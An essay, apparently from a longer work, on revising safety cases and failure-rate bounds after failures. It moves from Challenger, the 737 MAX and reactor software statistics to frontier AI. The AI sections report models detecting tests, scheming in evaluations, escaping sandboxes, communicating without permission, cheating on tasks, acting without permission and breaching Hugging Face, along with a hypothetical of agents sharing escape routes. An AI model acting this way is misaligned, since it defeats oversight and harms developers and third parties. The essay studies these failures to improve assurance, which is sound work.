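In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that estimates of the probability of losing a shuttle ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and NASA's managers the lowest. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one.

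The 24 flights before the Challenger accident could not settle this disagreement. At the engineers' figure of a 1 in 100 chance of loss per flight, the shuttle would complete 24 flights safely 79 per cent of the time, so the clean record favoured the managers' figure only slightly. By itself, the record supported an upper bound of about 12 per cent on the chance of loss per flight, at 95 per cent confidence. The loss of Challenger was evidence against the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, which implied only a 1 in 4,000 chance of any loss in 25 flights.

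The eroded rings would have been informative much earlier. The design relied on the premise that gas would not damage the seals, and any erosion would be surprising if that premise were true. Laboratory tests in 1977, four years before the first shuttle flew, had already shown a gap opening in the seals under pressure, the opposite of what the manufacturer assumed. Two NASA engineers recommended a redesign, but NASA rejected their judgement. The shuttle programme was therefore in the same position as the plant with the frozen sensor, except that it had no failures on record yet.

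Officials counted the flights with erosion as successes. On one flight, the erosion reached a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only after it was cut one full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared the ring to a bridge that isn't supposed to crack at all. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

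NASA had a mathematical model of the erosion, but it was fitted to data without an understanding of the physical process. Feynman noted that some measurements were twice the model's prediction and others half, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would not have been unusual. The leaks also showed that a ring could fail with little or no erosion. The worst erosion so far had reached a third of the ring's radius, but nobody could say how bad the next flight might be.

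### Explaining every failure away

An owner who is good at finding causes can make the opposite mistake and discount every failure. Since every failure has a cause, the owner can call each one a special case, repair the cause and remove the failure from the count on the grounds that it will not happen again. The official count would then still be zero after six failures.

Changing the definition of a failure has the same effect. Feynman reported many cracked turbine blades in the shuttle's main engines. The Federal Aviation Administration's rules would have counted these cracks as failures. NASA counted only a completely fractured blade as a failure, and Feynman noted that by this definition no engine had failed yet.

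Excluding some failures from a failure-rate estimate can be reasonable. Feynman reported that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. Many were early flights of new designs, whose errors engineers then found and fixed, so he considered 1 in 50 a fairer figure for mature rockets. He did not assume that fixing the known errors would bring the rate close to zero.

Feynman treated the main engines in the same way. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, 13 times in the first half and three times in the second. At a constant rate, the chance of so few failures in the second half would have been only about 1 per cent, so the repairs had probably helped. But some repairs might have missed the true cause, and other faults might not have appeared yet. Feynman guessed that there would be at least one surprise in the next 250,000 seconds.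 With 500 seconds to a mission, that is 1 in 500 per engine per mission, whereas NASA's managers claimed 1 in 100,000. His guess was fairly generous to the engines, since three failures in the last 125,000 seconds would suggest six in the next 250,000.

To test whether a cause was special, the owner should first apply the rule that excludes the failure to the successes as well. If the owner sets aside the old system's failures because a repair created a new system, the old system's clean demands must be set aside too, unless the owner can show why they still apply. If the owner excludes the frozen sensor because frost is exceptional, the 99 frosty demands that went well must be excluded too, and the claim must be limited to days without frost. It also helps to ask, as Bishop does about Ariane, how confident engineers would have been in the next flight if they had fixed the bug but skipped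 the 300 simulated launches.

The owner should then predict what will happen after the repairs and count failures from every cause. Suppose the shutdown system fails four times in 2,000 demands, from four different causes, and the owner repairs each one. If the old rate of 1 in 500 continued, the system would have slightly less than a 5 per cent chance of completing 1,500 demands without a failure. Completing that many after the last repair is good evidence that the repairs lowered the rate, though not yet that it is below 1 in 1,000. If instead a fifth cause produces a failure after about 500 demands, and a sixth after about 500 more, the failure rate is still about 1 in 500, because new causes are appearing as fast as the owner removes old ones.

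This test works only if the owner keeps a record of the failures that no longer count. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasons for dismissing a defeater and the assumptions behind them, so that reviewers can check the reasoning and reopen the question if circumstances change. For the frozen sensor, the assumption might be that a new heater keeps it above freezing, in which case the old failure would count again if the heater broke.

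## Revising the case, restricting operation and claiming a bound again

After the diagnosis, the owner of the shutdown system has to decide what the safety case should now claim and whether the plant should keep running in the meantime. The first decision doesn't settle the second, because a plant can sometimes run at acceptable risk while the owner rebuilds a claim, and should sometimes stop even though nobody has refuted anything.

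### Choosing a revision

| What investigators found | What to do with the claim |
|---|---|
| The record still supports the figure, and no premise is false. | Leave the claim alone and log the event. |
| The premises hold, but the record no longer supports the figure. | Claim a higher failure rate, or the same rate with less confidence. |
| A premise is false in conditions that the owner can recognise and avoid. | Limit the claim to the remaining conditions. |
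| A premise is false, but a repair or new evidence could support a substitute. | Replace the premise and collect the evidence. |
| The record rejects the figure, or the evidence behind it is unreliable. | Withdraw the claim, and the whole safety case if the rest depends on it. |

Two random failures in the plant's 2,000 demands justify only a weaker claim. Together with the 3,000 clean tests, this record supports a failure rate of 1 in 790 at 95 per cent confidence, or the original 1 in 1,000 at 88 per cent. The weaker figure is useful only if the rest of the plant can tolerate it, as it could at Sizewell B. If the owner weakened the claim after every failure, it would be worthless because no record could refute it. The owner can prevent this by deciding the worst tolerable rate beforehand. If that rate is 1 in 500, a fifth failure in the 2,000 demands would mean the combined record no longer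 supports it at 95 per cent confidence.

Limiting the claim to days without frost is honest but does not protect anyone by itself, because the shutdown system may still be needed during a frost. The owner also has to stop the plant before a frost or provide another way of stopping it in an emergency. A car company can restrict operation more easily, by keeping its cars off the road when it snows.

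If the failure alarm was not working during the tests, the owner has no usable test record to support even a weaker or narrower claim, and should withdraw its claim until there is better evidence.

### Responding to a violated indicator

When a safety performance indicator crosses its threshold, Ratiu and colleagues expect the car manufacturer to update the safety case and its indicators, the way the cars operate, and the cars themselves. New indicators might cover a hazard that nobody had listed, or give an earlier warning of a known one. Changes to operation include shorter maintenance intervals and restrictions, which range from lowering the cars' speed or keeping them out of certain areas to grounding the fleet. Changes to the cars include new software and new training data for their machine-learning components.

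How quickly the manufacturer must act depends on how much the risk has risen and on the size of the fleet. Suppose a fault causes one crash in 10 million kilometres, and each car drives 100 kilometres a day. A fleet of 1,000 cars will have about one crash every 100 days, so the manufacturer might have time to write and test a repair. A fleet of 100,000 cars will have about one crash a day, so about 90 crashes will happen before a three-month repair is ready. The larger fleet needs a restriction immediately, before anyone fully understands the fault.

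Ratiu and colleagues acknowledge that engineers may not find the cause in time, and that the restriction may be too weak. They also want a root-cause analysis for every violation, which could be expensive because engineers would also have to investigate false alarms.

### Tracing which evidence a change invalidates

A repair can invalidate evidence in seemingly unrelated parts of the safety case. In *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, Jaradat, Graydon and Bate (2014) propose giving each item of evidence a version number and an input manifest, which lists the designs and documents, with their versions, that engineers used to produce the evidence. Software can then search the manifests for anything out of date.

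Their example is a system that monitors the fuel in a heavy road vehicle, where running out of fuel also cuts the power to the steering and brakes. Engineers had used a model checker to show that the software design was free of livelock, a state in which the parts of a program keep running but make no progress. Suppose they later simplify the design by moving the fuel-estimation tasks into the part that gives low-fuel warnings. The design is now at version 1.1, but the livelock analysis used an earlier version, so the tool flags the analysis as suspect. With enough information, it could also follow indirect links, such as from a component's life test to a failure analysis that used the result, and then to a fault tree.

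Jaradat, Graydon and Bate had not built or evaluated the tool. A version number can't show whether a change matters, so correcting a typo in the design document would raise the same flag. The tool also would not have discovered the frost problem, because no document had changed. But it could help afterwards if the manifest for the 3,000 tests lists the operational profile. Adding frost to the profile will then flag all 3,000, and an engineer can decide that they are still good evidence about warm days.

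*Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases* (Jaradat, 2018) uses safety contracts to try to identify which parts of a safety case a change does and does not affect, so that engineers repeat less work. A safety contract records what a component guarantees as long as certain assumptions hold. Jaradat took up the problem partly because safety standards gave no guidelines for maintaining a safety case.

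### Recalculating the risk from operating data

Knowing which claim has failed doesn't tell the owner how much more dangerous the system has become. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) addresses this by putting operating data into the original risk calculation. Its example is an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a neural network to estimate its position. The accident to avoid is running off the side of the runway. One of several barriers against this disengages the network when it can no longer be trusted, for instance because the runway markings are obscured.

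The barrier failed in 8 of 32 flight tests, so its estimated probability of working is 24/32, or 0.75. Denney and Pai set an indicator that allows at most two failures in ten taxi operations. Then the operator, wanting to clear the runway faster, lets the aircraft stray further before the barrier acts. Judged by the original requirement, the barrier now fails in four operations out of ten. Adding these to the tests gives

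(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 0.714

Denney and Pai also raise the estimated probability of obscured markings, from 10/200 to 14/210. With both changes, the probability of running off the runway rises from 1.60 to 2.39 in 100,000, a ratio of 1.49. The new probability is still in the same category of the risk matrix, so they suggest that the operator's change may be acceptable. But if the operator also delays the emergency braking, the probability rises to about 24 in 100,000, which is fifteen times the approved level and breaches the safety target.

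The operator might not notice this gradual loss of safety margins, which Denney and Pai call practical drift, because even at the final rate there would be a 79 per cent chance of completing 1,000 taxi operations without an accident. The calculation can reveal the drift before anyone is hurt.

The indicator, which allows no more than two failures in ten operations, would raise an alarm 47 per cent of the time even if the barrier worked exactly 75 per cent of the time, as the safety case claimed. The calculation also pools ten operations of the relaxed barrier with 32 tests of the original one. If the relaxation matters, the tests inflate the estimate of the barrier's success rate, which is 0.6 from the ten operations alone. The update also counts ten demands on the barrier but only four occasions when the markings were obscured, although in this scenario the demands arise from obscured markings.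 Correcting either count would raise the ratio above 1.49.

### Deciding whether to keep operating

Whether to keep operating depends on the consequences of a failure as well as its recalculated probability. Suppose two plants have the same shutdown system and the same record of two failures in 5,000 demands. An assessor who started with a uniform prior now expects about 1 failure in 1,700 demands. If each plant receives 100 demands a year, the assessor expects 0.06 failures per plant over another year of operation.

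At the first plant, a late stop spoils a batch of paint worth £100,000, so another year of operation costs £6,000 on average, and closing the plant would cost far more. At the second, a late stop releases a gas that would kill 50 people, so another year of operation would kill three people on average. The first owner should probably keep the plant running and the second should not, although both have the same 88 per cent confidence in the bound.

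The second owner should not wait until the record justifies rejecting the bound either. The rejection test is designed to avoid rejecting a true claim too soon, but here a mistaken decision to keep operating can kill people, while a mistaken closure only costs money. Conversely, the paint manufacturer might reasonably keep running after six failures, even with no valid claim about the failure rate.

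### The Boeing 737 MAX between two crashes

A Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed in October 2018 after a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high and flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Eight days later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to deal with this kind of failure. The FAA had already decided that the permanent solution was a design change.

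In December the FAA estimated the risk of leaving MCAS as it was. Even with the directive in force, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft could have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life, with over 2,900 deaths, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*. The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying. Between the first crash and the second, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more, bringing the fleet to 387. The second crash, of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX in March 2019, killed everyone on board, and the FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022).

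The committee's majority staff wrote the report, according to its press release, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). Its judgements are harsh, but the forecast of 15 crashes came from the FAA. The committee describes this forecast as one crash every two years, which overstates the danger in the first few months because most of the 4,800 aircraft had not been built yet.

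By a rough calculation, the FAA was accepting about a 3 per cent chance of another crash before the fix. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would be one per 9,600 aircraft-years, and about 400 aircraft flying from December to July would accumulate some 250 aircraft-years. The chance would be perhaps twice as high if many of the aircraft flew for only part of the 30 years. At roughly 190 deaths per crash, even the lower figure means about five deaths on average.

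At 3,000 flying hours a year, one crash in 9,600 aircraft-years is also about 35 times aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per system in a billion hours. The FAA therefore did not need a second crash to know that MCAS fell short. It had to decide whether a chance of about 3 per cent of another crash over a few months was acceptable, given the cost of grounding the fleet.

The 3 per cent figure depended on the assumption that only 1 in 100 pilots would fail to respond correctly if MCAS activated by mistake. There were already reasons to doubt this. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic. Boeing could find no record of having told the FAA. The Lion Air crew had also failed to save their aircraft, although they had not known that MCAS existed. The directive may have helped later crews, but it still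 relied on pilots to compensate for the fault.

The second crash is evidence against the assumption that one pilot in 100 would fail. At the FAA's estimated rate, the chance of a crash in the 14 weeks after the analysis was about 1 per cent. If one pilot in four would fail, the chance would have been about 20 per cent.

Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, defended the decision by telling the committee's staff that pilots are part of the system and that the FAA relies on them to do certain things. The FAA's administrator, Stephen Dickson, told a hearing that the agency had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash, but he later wrote that it had known about the faulty sensor and its effect on MCAS. Bahrami was not familiar with the details of the risk analysis, and the committee never learned which senior officials knew of it.

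AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* reports that a later Department of Transportation review found that the FAA's guidance for assessing risk after an accident was a decade old and that the agency lacked quantified data on human factors. The estimate of 1 in 100 pilots needed such data. The review also found that the FAA delayed grounding the aircraft after the second crash because it was obtaining more detailed data, not because managers had overruled its staff. This explains the delay in March but doesn't address the objection to the December decision.

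### Whether the count restarts after a repair

Boeing's repair included a new software architecture that used two flight-control computers at once, and the FAA ran multiple tests of how the architecture handled failures. A change like this raises the question of how much of the old record still counts.

Littlewood and Wright (1997) faced this question while assessing a reactor's software-based protection system, and discuss it in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*. The target was at most 1 failure in 1,000 demands. Showing this with 99 per cent confidence takes about 4,600 demands without a failure. If the system failed during the test, the regulator would insist on a repair, since it would not license software with a known fault. The repaired software would then have to pass the same test from the beginning. The regulator considered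 this rule cautious because successes before the repair would not count.

Littlewood and Wright point out that repeating the original test after a repair ignores the earlier failure. An early failure suggests that the software is poor, perhaps because the developers were careless or the problem is hard, and fixing one fault doesn't remove that suspicion. They propose keeping the whole record, including the failure, and assuming that the repair did not change the failure rate. With one failure, the system then needs 6,635 demands in all. If it failed on demand 1,000, it must complete another 5,635 without a failure, about 1,000 more than the original test required. If it failed on demand 4,602, the last of the original test, it needs only 2,033 more.

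The shutdown system's bound has 95 per cent confidence, so one failure raises the number of demands needed to support it from 3,000 to about 4,740. The table compares the two rules after a repair.

| Demand on which the system failed, counting from the first test | Further clean demands if the old record counts | Further clean demands if the count restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4,730 | 3,000 |
| 1,740 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
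| 4,000 (the 1,000th in the plant) | 740 | 3,000 |
| 5,000 (the 2,000th in the plant) | 0 | 3,000 |

Keeping the old record is therefore the more cautious rule only if the failure came before about demand 1,740. In the last row, the owner could claim the bound again without running the repaired software at all.

Littlewood and Wright prefer to set the target as a probability of surviving a certain number of future demands, which is closer to what the owner wants to know. With this kind of target, a failure always makes the next test longer than the first one, however late the failure comes. This is because, with a uniform prior, the expected failure rate is about 1/*n* after *n* demands without a failure and 2/*n* with one, so the total number of demands has to double to bring the rate back to where it was. For the shutdown system, 3,000 clean demands give a 95 per cent chance of surviving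 the next 157. After one failure, the same chance requires about 6,040 demands in all, so a system that failed on demand 3,000 would need about 3,040 more.

Littlewood and Wright defend giving the developers no credit for removing a fault on the grounds that nobody knows how much it contributed to the failure rate. The limited evidence they had suggested that the contributions of individual faults differ by several orders of magnitude and can be tiny, so even a perfect repair might make almost no difference.

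They admit that their model leaves out the possibility that a repair makes the software worse, because they did not know how to include it. This omission matters most when the failure came late. Suppose the shutdown system failed on demand 4,000 and the repair introduced a fault that raises the failure rate to 1 in 500. The software would have a 23 per cent chance of completing the 740 further demands without failure. If the count restarted, its chance of completing 3,000 without failure would be 0.25 per cent.

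Keeping the old record protects against a repair that achieved little, while restarting protects against one that did harm. An owner worried about both can apply whichever rule requires more clean demands. A stricter owner could count the failure but discard the earlier successes, which would require about 4,740 clean demands after the repair, regardless of when the failure occurred.

Chambers would discard the earlier successes after any change. In the mailing-list exchange with Jones, he cites the outage of 2 July 2019 at the internet company Cloudflare, when one bad firewall rule took down a large part of the internet. The outage is a good reason not to assume that a repair is harmless, but it doesn't show that every change is disastrous. Even someone who accepts Chambers's view has no reason to ignore the earlier failure, because a team whose first version failed early may well produce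 a second version with similar problems. Littlewood and Wright make this point even about a system that the same team rebuilds from scratch.

Even when a repair is proved to have done no harm, assuming that it changed nothing can give too much confidence in a failure-rate bound. Suppose that, just before the repair, an assessor gives a probability of 90 per cent to a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 demands and 10 per cent to a rate of 1 in 100. The repaired system then completes 740 demands without a failure. If the repair changed nothing, a system that fails once in 100 demands would almost never get that far, so confidence in the bound of 1 in 1,000 rises to 99.99 per cent. If the repair would instead have improved a bad system from 1 in 100 to 1 in 900, that system would be safer but would still violate the bound. It would also be harder to detect, because it would have a 44 per cent chance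 of completing the 740 demands. Confidence in the bound would then be only 95 per cent.

Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao returned to the subject in a 2020 paper, cited by Salako and Muhammad, on replacing software with a version thought to be better. In the exchange with Jones, Strigini mentions later work that allows for changes to a car or to the way people use it. He adds that strong claims are still hard to prove, and that confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand. An owner who wants to count a repair in the system's favour therefore needs evidence about the repair itself, such as an analysis showing which demands it could affect.

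In the frozen-sensor example, such an analysis can avoid most of the retesting. Suppose the owner installs a heater, and engineers show that it cannot affect the system on warm days. The 3,000 tests and the 1,900 warm demands in the plant, all without a failure, then still count. If frost accounts for 5 per cent of demands, about 650 failure-free tests in the cold would be enough to claim again, at 95 per cent confidence, an overall failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 (allowing a 2.5 per cent chance of error for each kind of weather). This estimate treats the heated system as new in frost. If the owner instead keeps the old record of one failure in 100 frosty demands and assumes that the heater changed nothing, about 880 tests are needed. This figure is more cautious because the failure came early in the frosty record, but it is still far below the original 3,000.

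## Applying the procedure to frontier AI systems

Developers of frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, have started to write safety cases too. A popular model can handle far more conversations than the shutdown system will ever receive demands, so a short record is less of a problem. It is harder to establish whether the tests resemble real use and whether one failure makes the next more likely. Many of the developers' claims also contain no failure rate, which makes it even more important to read the claim first.

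### Claims with and without rates

No failure record can violate the following safety commitments until someone decides how much risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal, would have developers explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe harms, rules out deploying a model with "High" capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes a similar commitment from Anthropic's policy in 2025, to an "affirmative case" explaining how the company had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals (goals their developers did not intend) to acceptable levels.

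Rates appear further down in the argument, as evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, cite a training method that OpenAI and Apollo Research used to cut scheming (roughly, the covert pursuit of unintended goals) from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. They read this as an implicit argument for risk reduction, in which the developer may accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. In their own sketch of a safety case, they use placeholders for the rates, such as an "X%" reduction in deceptive behaviour.

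| Claim | Kind of claim | Effect of one contrary case |
|---|---|---|
| The model schemes in under 1 per cent of cases. | Rate | One more failure to count |
| The model cannot carry out a new kind of cyberattack. | Universal | Refutes the claim |
| Agents in the test environment cannot reach the internet. | Universal | Refutes the claim |
| The remaining risk is acceptable. | Judgement | Depends on the limit, if anyone has set one |

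The 1 per cent comes from scenarios that testers wrote to tempt a model to scheme, so it is also not a failure rate in use. Ordinary users may create such situations much less often, or in forms that the testers did not think of. Without an operational profile, the figure can show that one version schemes less than another on the same scenarios, but not how often either will scheme in use.

### Whether AI developers have misunderstood safety cases

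Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case without most of the method behind it. In the work they criticise, developers finish a model, look for dangerous behaviour and argue that the model is safe to release because they found none. They reply that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, not because they don't crash in tests. They want safety cases to begin with a list of hazards before training and to continue until the developer retires the system.

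Feakins and colleagues also make smaller criticisms. One published template offers evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Another proposal would turn successful arguments into fixed standards, although British regulators adopted safety cases partly to get away from such standards. Feakins and colleagues conclude that if AI developers carry over none of the established techniques, the record of safety cases in nuclear power or aviation is no reason to use safety cases for AI.

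*Safety cases for frontier AI* includes design and training in its definition of development, so the complaint about timing applies more to how much detail researchers have given than to what they intended to cover. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues separately that developers would do better to focus on collecting evidence than on writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues answer that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development.

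Their remedy alone would not produce a failure-rate bound. In 2010, Habli, Hawkins and Kelly had pointed to the large inductive gap between a good development process and a low failure rate, and the gap is presumably no smaller for language models. But their complaint about timing became much more pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI's models caused damage during testing, before a safety case limited to deployment would have applied.

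### A million tests and a billion conversations

Suppose a developer claims that a model gives dangerous help in at most 1 conversation in a million. By the rule of three, about 3 million test conversations without a failure support this at 95 per cent confidence. The model then has a billion conversations with the public. If its failure rate is exactly at the bound, the expected number of failures is

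1,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1,000

A newspaper could report a different failure every day for more than two years without refuting the claimed bound on the failure rate. The developer may still have been wrong to release the model. A thousand sets of usable instructions for a weapon would be intolerable even though a thousand rude answers would not, so the developer has to consider the total number of failures when choosing the bound.

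Promising that there will probably be no failure at all takes far more testing. With the uniform prior, the shutdown system needed 3,000 clean demands, about 19 times 157, for a 95 per cent chance of handling the next 157 without a failure. At the same ratio, a developer needs about 19 billion clean test conversations for a 95 per cent chance that the next billion will pass without a failure.

The large number of conversations makes a false bound easier to detect. If the true rate is exactly at the bound, a billion conversations will usually produce between about 940 and 1,060 failures, and the probability of 1,100 or more is about 1 in 1,000. A developer who could count every failure would therefore soon notice a rate only 10 per cent above the bound, whereas the owner of the shutdown system would usually miss a rate of twice the bound.

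But nobody reads a billion conversations. Suppose they contain 1,000 failures, and an automated monitor catches 80 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 harmless conversation in 10,000. It will flag 800 real failures and about 100,000 harmless conversations. Reviewers who check 5,000 of the flags will find about 40 real failures, though chance could easily make that 28 or 52. The developer still has to estimate the rate from a few dozen events, and also has to know how many failures the monitor misses.

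These calculations assume that users encounter failures by accident, but some search for them and share what they find. Once a prompt that produces dangerous help half the time is circulating online, the average failure rate over earlier conversations is a poor predictor of the rate for the next thousand people who use that prompt.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

A test that only counts failures shows whether the model failed on each prompt, but not how likely it was to fail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic estimate that likelihood, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability. Language models generate text by assigning probabilities to possible next words, so testers can calculate how likely a model is to give a particular harmful answer even if it never gives that answer in testing. They can also estimate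 the probability by asking the same question many times.

They then look at how the highest elicitation probability, *p*, grows as they try more prompts. Extreme value theory, the statistics engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century, suggests that for a wide class of distributions −ln(−ln *p*) rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Testers can fit a line to the prompts with the highest probabilities in a small sample and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

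Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10<sup>9</sup>, and the worst of 1,000 has 1 in 10<sup>6</sup>. The exponent has fallen by a third. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 will have a probability of 1 in 10<sup>4</sup>, and the worst of a million about 1 in 60. Testers who had tried only 1,000 prompts and seen no harmful answer could therefore expect one of the million prompts to be dangerous.

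Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict several kinds of bad behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry, at up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. However, small errors in the measured probabilities grow in the forecast. If the worst of the 1,000 prompts in the example had a probability of 1 in 3 million instead of 1 in a million, the forecast for a million prompts would be about 1 in 260 instead of 1 in 60.

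The method improves on counting failures because it can predict failures even when testing found none. But it also assumes that the line continues beyond the tested range, and, like counting, it needs the test prompts to come from the same mix as real ones. If a company tests ordinary questions and then releases the model to people who are trying to break it, the forecast doesn't cover the prompts those people will send.

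### When models recognise tests

Unlike a valve, a language model may behave differently during a test than in real use, because its input often contains signs that the situation is artificial. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The score is the chance that a model, given one of each, rates the test transcript as more test-like. The best model scored 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.92 for the human baseline.

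Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of tests, behaves well whenever it does, and passes 3,000 tests without a failure. Only the roughly 300 tests it did not recognise are evidence about its behaviour when it takes the situation to be real, so the results support a failure-rate bound of 1 in 100 for real use, instead of 1 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, passing even a million of them supports no bound for real use.

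Recognising tests can also make training look more successful than it was. Suppose a model schemes in 10 per cent of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none of the others. If training only raises the share of tests it recognises from zero to 95 per cent, the measured rate will fall from 10 per cent to 0.5 per cent, with no change in the model's behaviour in use. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), which describes the OpenAI and Apollo experiments, reports evidence that awareness of being tested reduces covert behaviour, and its results do not rule out that this explains part of the improvement. Test awareness need not explain all of it, but the fall to under 1 per cent in those experiments is weaker evidence about real use than it looks.

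### New versions and longer tasks

A developer's record is also hard to carry over from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited use by employees, it failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured. In one case, it had instructions to post its results only to an internal chat service. Where earlier models had given up, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated virtual computer it was working in, and then posted the results publicly.

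The sandbox had therefore looked secure partly because earlier models did not keep trying, much as the Ariane software had looked reliable on slower rockets. The unit of measurement also matters, because a failure rate per task measured on ten-minute tasks leaves out what a model might try in the second hour of a longer one.

OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then replayed a small set of earlier situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the misses low in severity. This is reasonable evidence that the repair works on known failures, but we can't estimate a new failure rate from it because the replayed situations aren't a sample of future use.

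A newer version can also be less safe. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, quotes the company's explanation that the new model did worse than the old one on alignment tests, was less honest about its own actions and would proceed without permission. If OpenAI had applied GPT-6 Astra's record to the new version, it would have overestimated the new version's safety.

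### Agents that share what they find

Models increasingly work as agents that carry out tasks by running code and using other software. A developer may run hundreds of copies at once, and if the copies can communicate, their failures are not independent.

Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. If the agents are isolated from each other, the expected number of escapes is 0.1. Suppose instead that any agent that finds a way out tells all the others, and they all use it. There is a 9.5 per cent chance that at least one agent finds a way out, in which case all 1,000 escape, so the expected number of escapes is 95. Tests of single agents would correctly measure the rate of 1 in 10,000, but the rate per agent in the group is about 950 times higher, and running more single-agent tests would not reveal it.

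### What OpenAI had claimed before July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to be isolated reached the internet, compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A main cause was that the agents were looking for answers to their test problems.

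OpenAI's published standard required risks to be "sufficiently minimized" but set no failure rate that the breach could exceed. It also hardly applied to models under test, because the Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development only for a model that reached "Critical" capability, the higher of its two levels. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards among its research categories, for which OpenAI was still developing threat models and advanced evaluations.

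The test set-up, however, relied on two universal claims, whether or not anyone had written them into a safety case: agents without internet access could not get it, and agents working on separate tasks could not communicate. One counterexample was enough to refute either claim, and OpenAI had one for each well before July. According to its timeline, an agent left a message for others on 12 May and an agent reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know what it meant.

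The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes an earlier case, from April, in which a group of agents was supposed to use only local files. When the agents had trouble sharing the files, one uploaded them to the public internet and sent the others the link.

OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, after the agents' activity had brought down a shared internal service. Its staff blocked one known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the agents' messages. The tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents were communicating again and had internet access by another route. OpenAI had repaired the fault without withdrawing the claim of isolation, and these events refuted that claim again.

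OpenAI linked the breach to its agents on 20 July, a day after an alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that by then OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The independent evidence therefore covers the attack but not the two months in which OpenAI could have prevented it.

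### Where a failure rate would have helped

Counting events other than breaches could have given a warning. When OpenAI searched old records after the incident, it found that attempts to probe the test infrastructure and serious cases of unauthorised communication had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. A safety performance indicator with a threshold on either rate might have stopped the run. However, the search makes such an indicator look more effective than it would have been at the time, because OpenAI had since improved its monitor using what it learned from the investigation about the behaviour to look for.

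The failures were also concentrated in a minority of the tasks. OpenAI's models had never correctly solved 198 of the 898 test problems (22 per cent), and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An average over all 898 problems would have hidden a risk that arose mainly when a problem seemed impossible and the agents kept trying. This is one of Koopman's risk hot-spots, and developers can look for it by reporting failure rates separately for tasks that no model has solved.

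### Failed alignment or missing security

People who work on AI safety have mostly treated the breach as a failure of alignment, which means getting a model to act as its developers intend. OpenAI's account supports this interpretation. It describes agents cheating on tasks, persisting when a task looked impossible, communicating without permission and adopting one another's goals. Training had reinforced some of the cheating. On the alignment view, such incidents will get worse as agents become more capable and learn to hide their reasoning.

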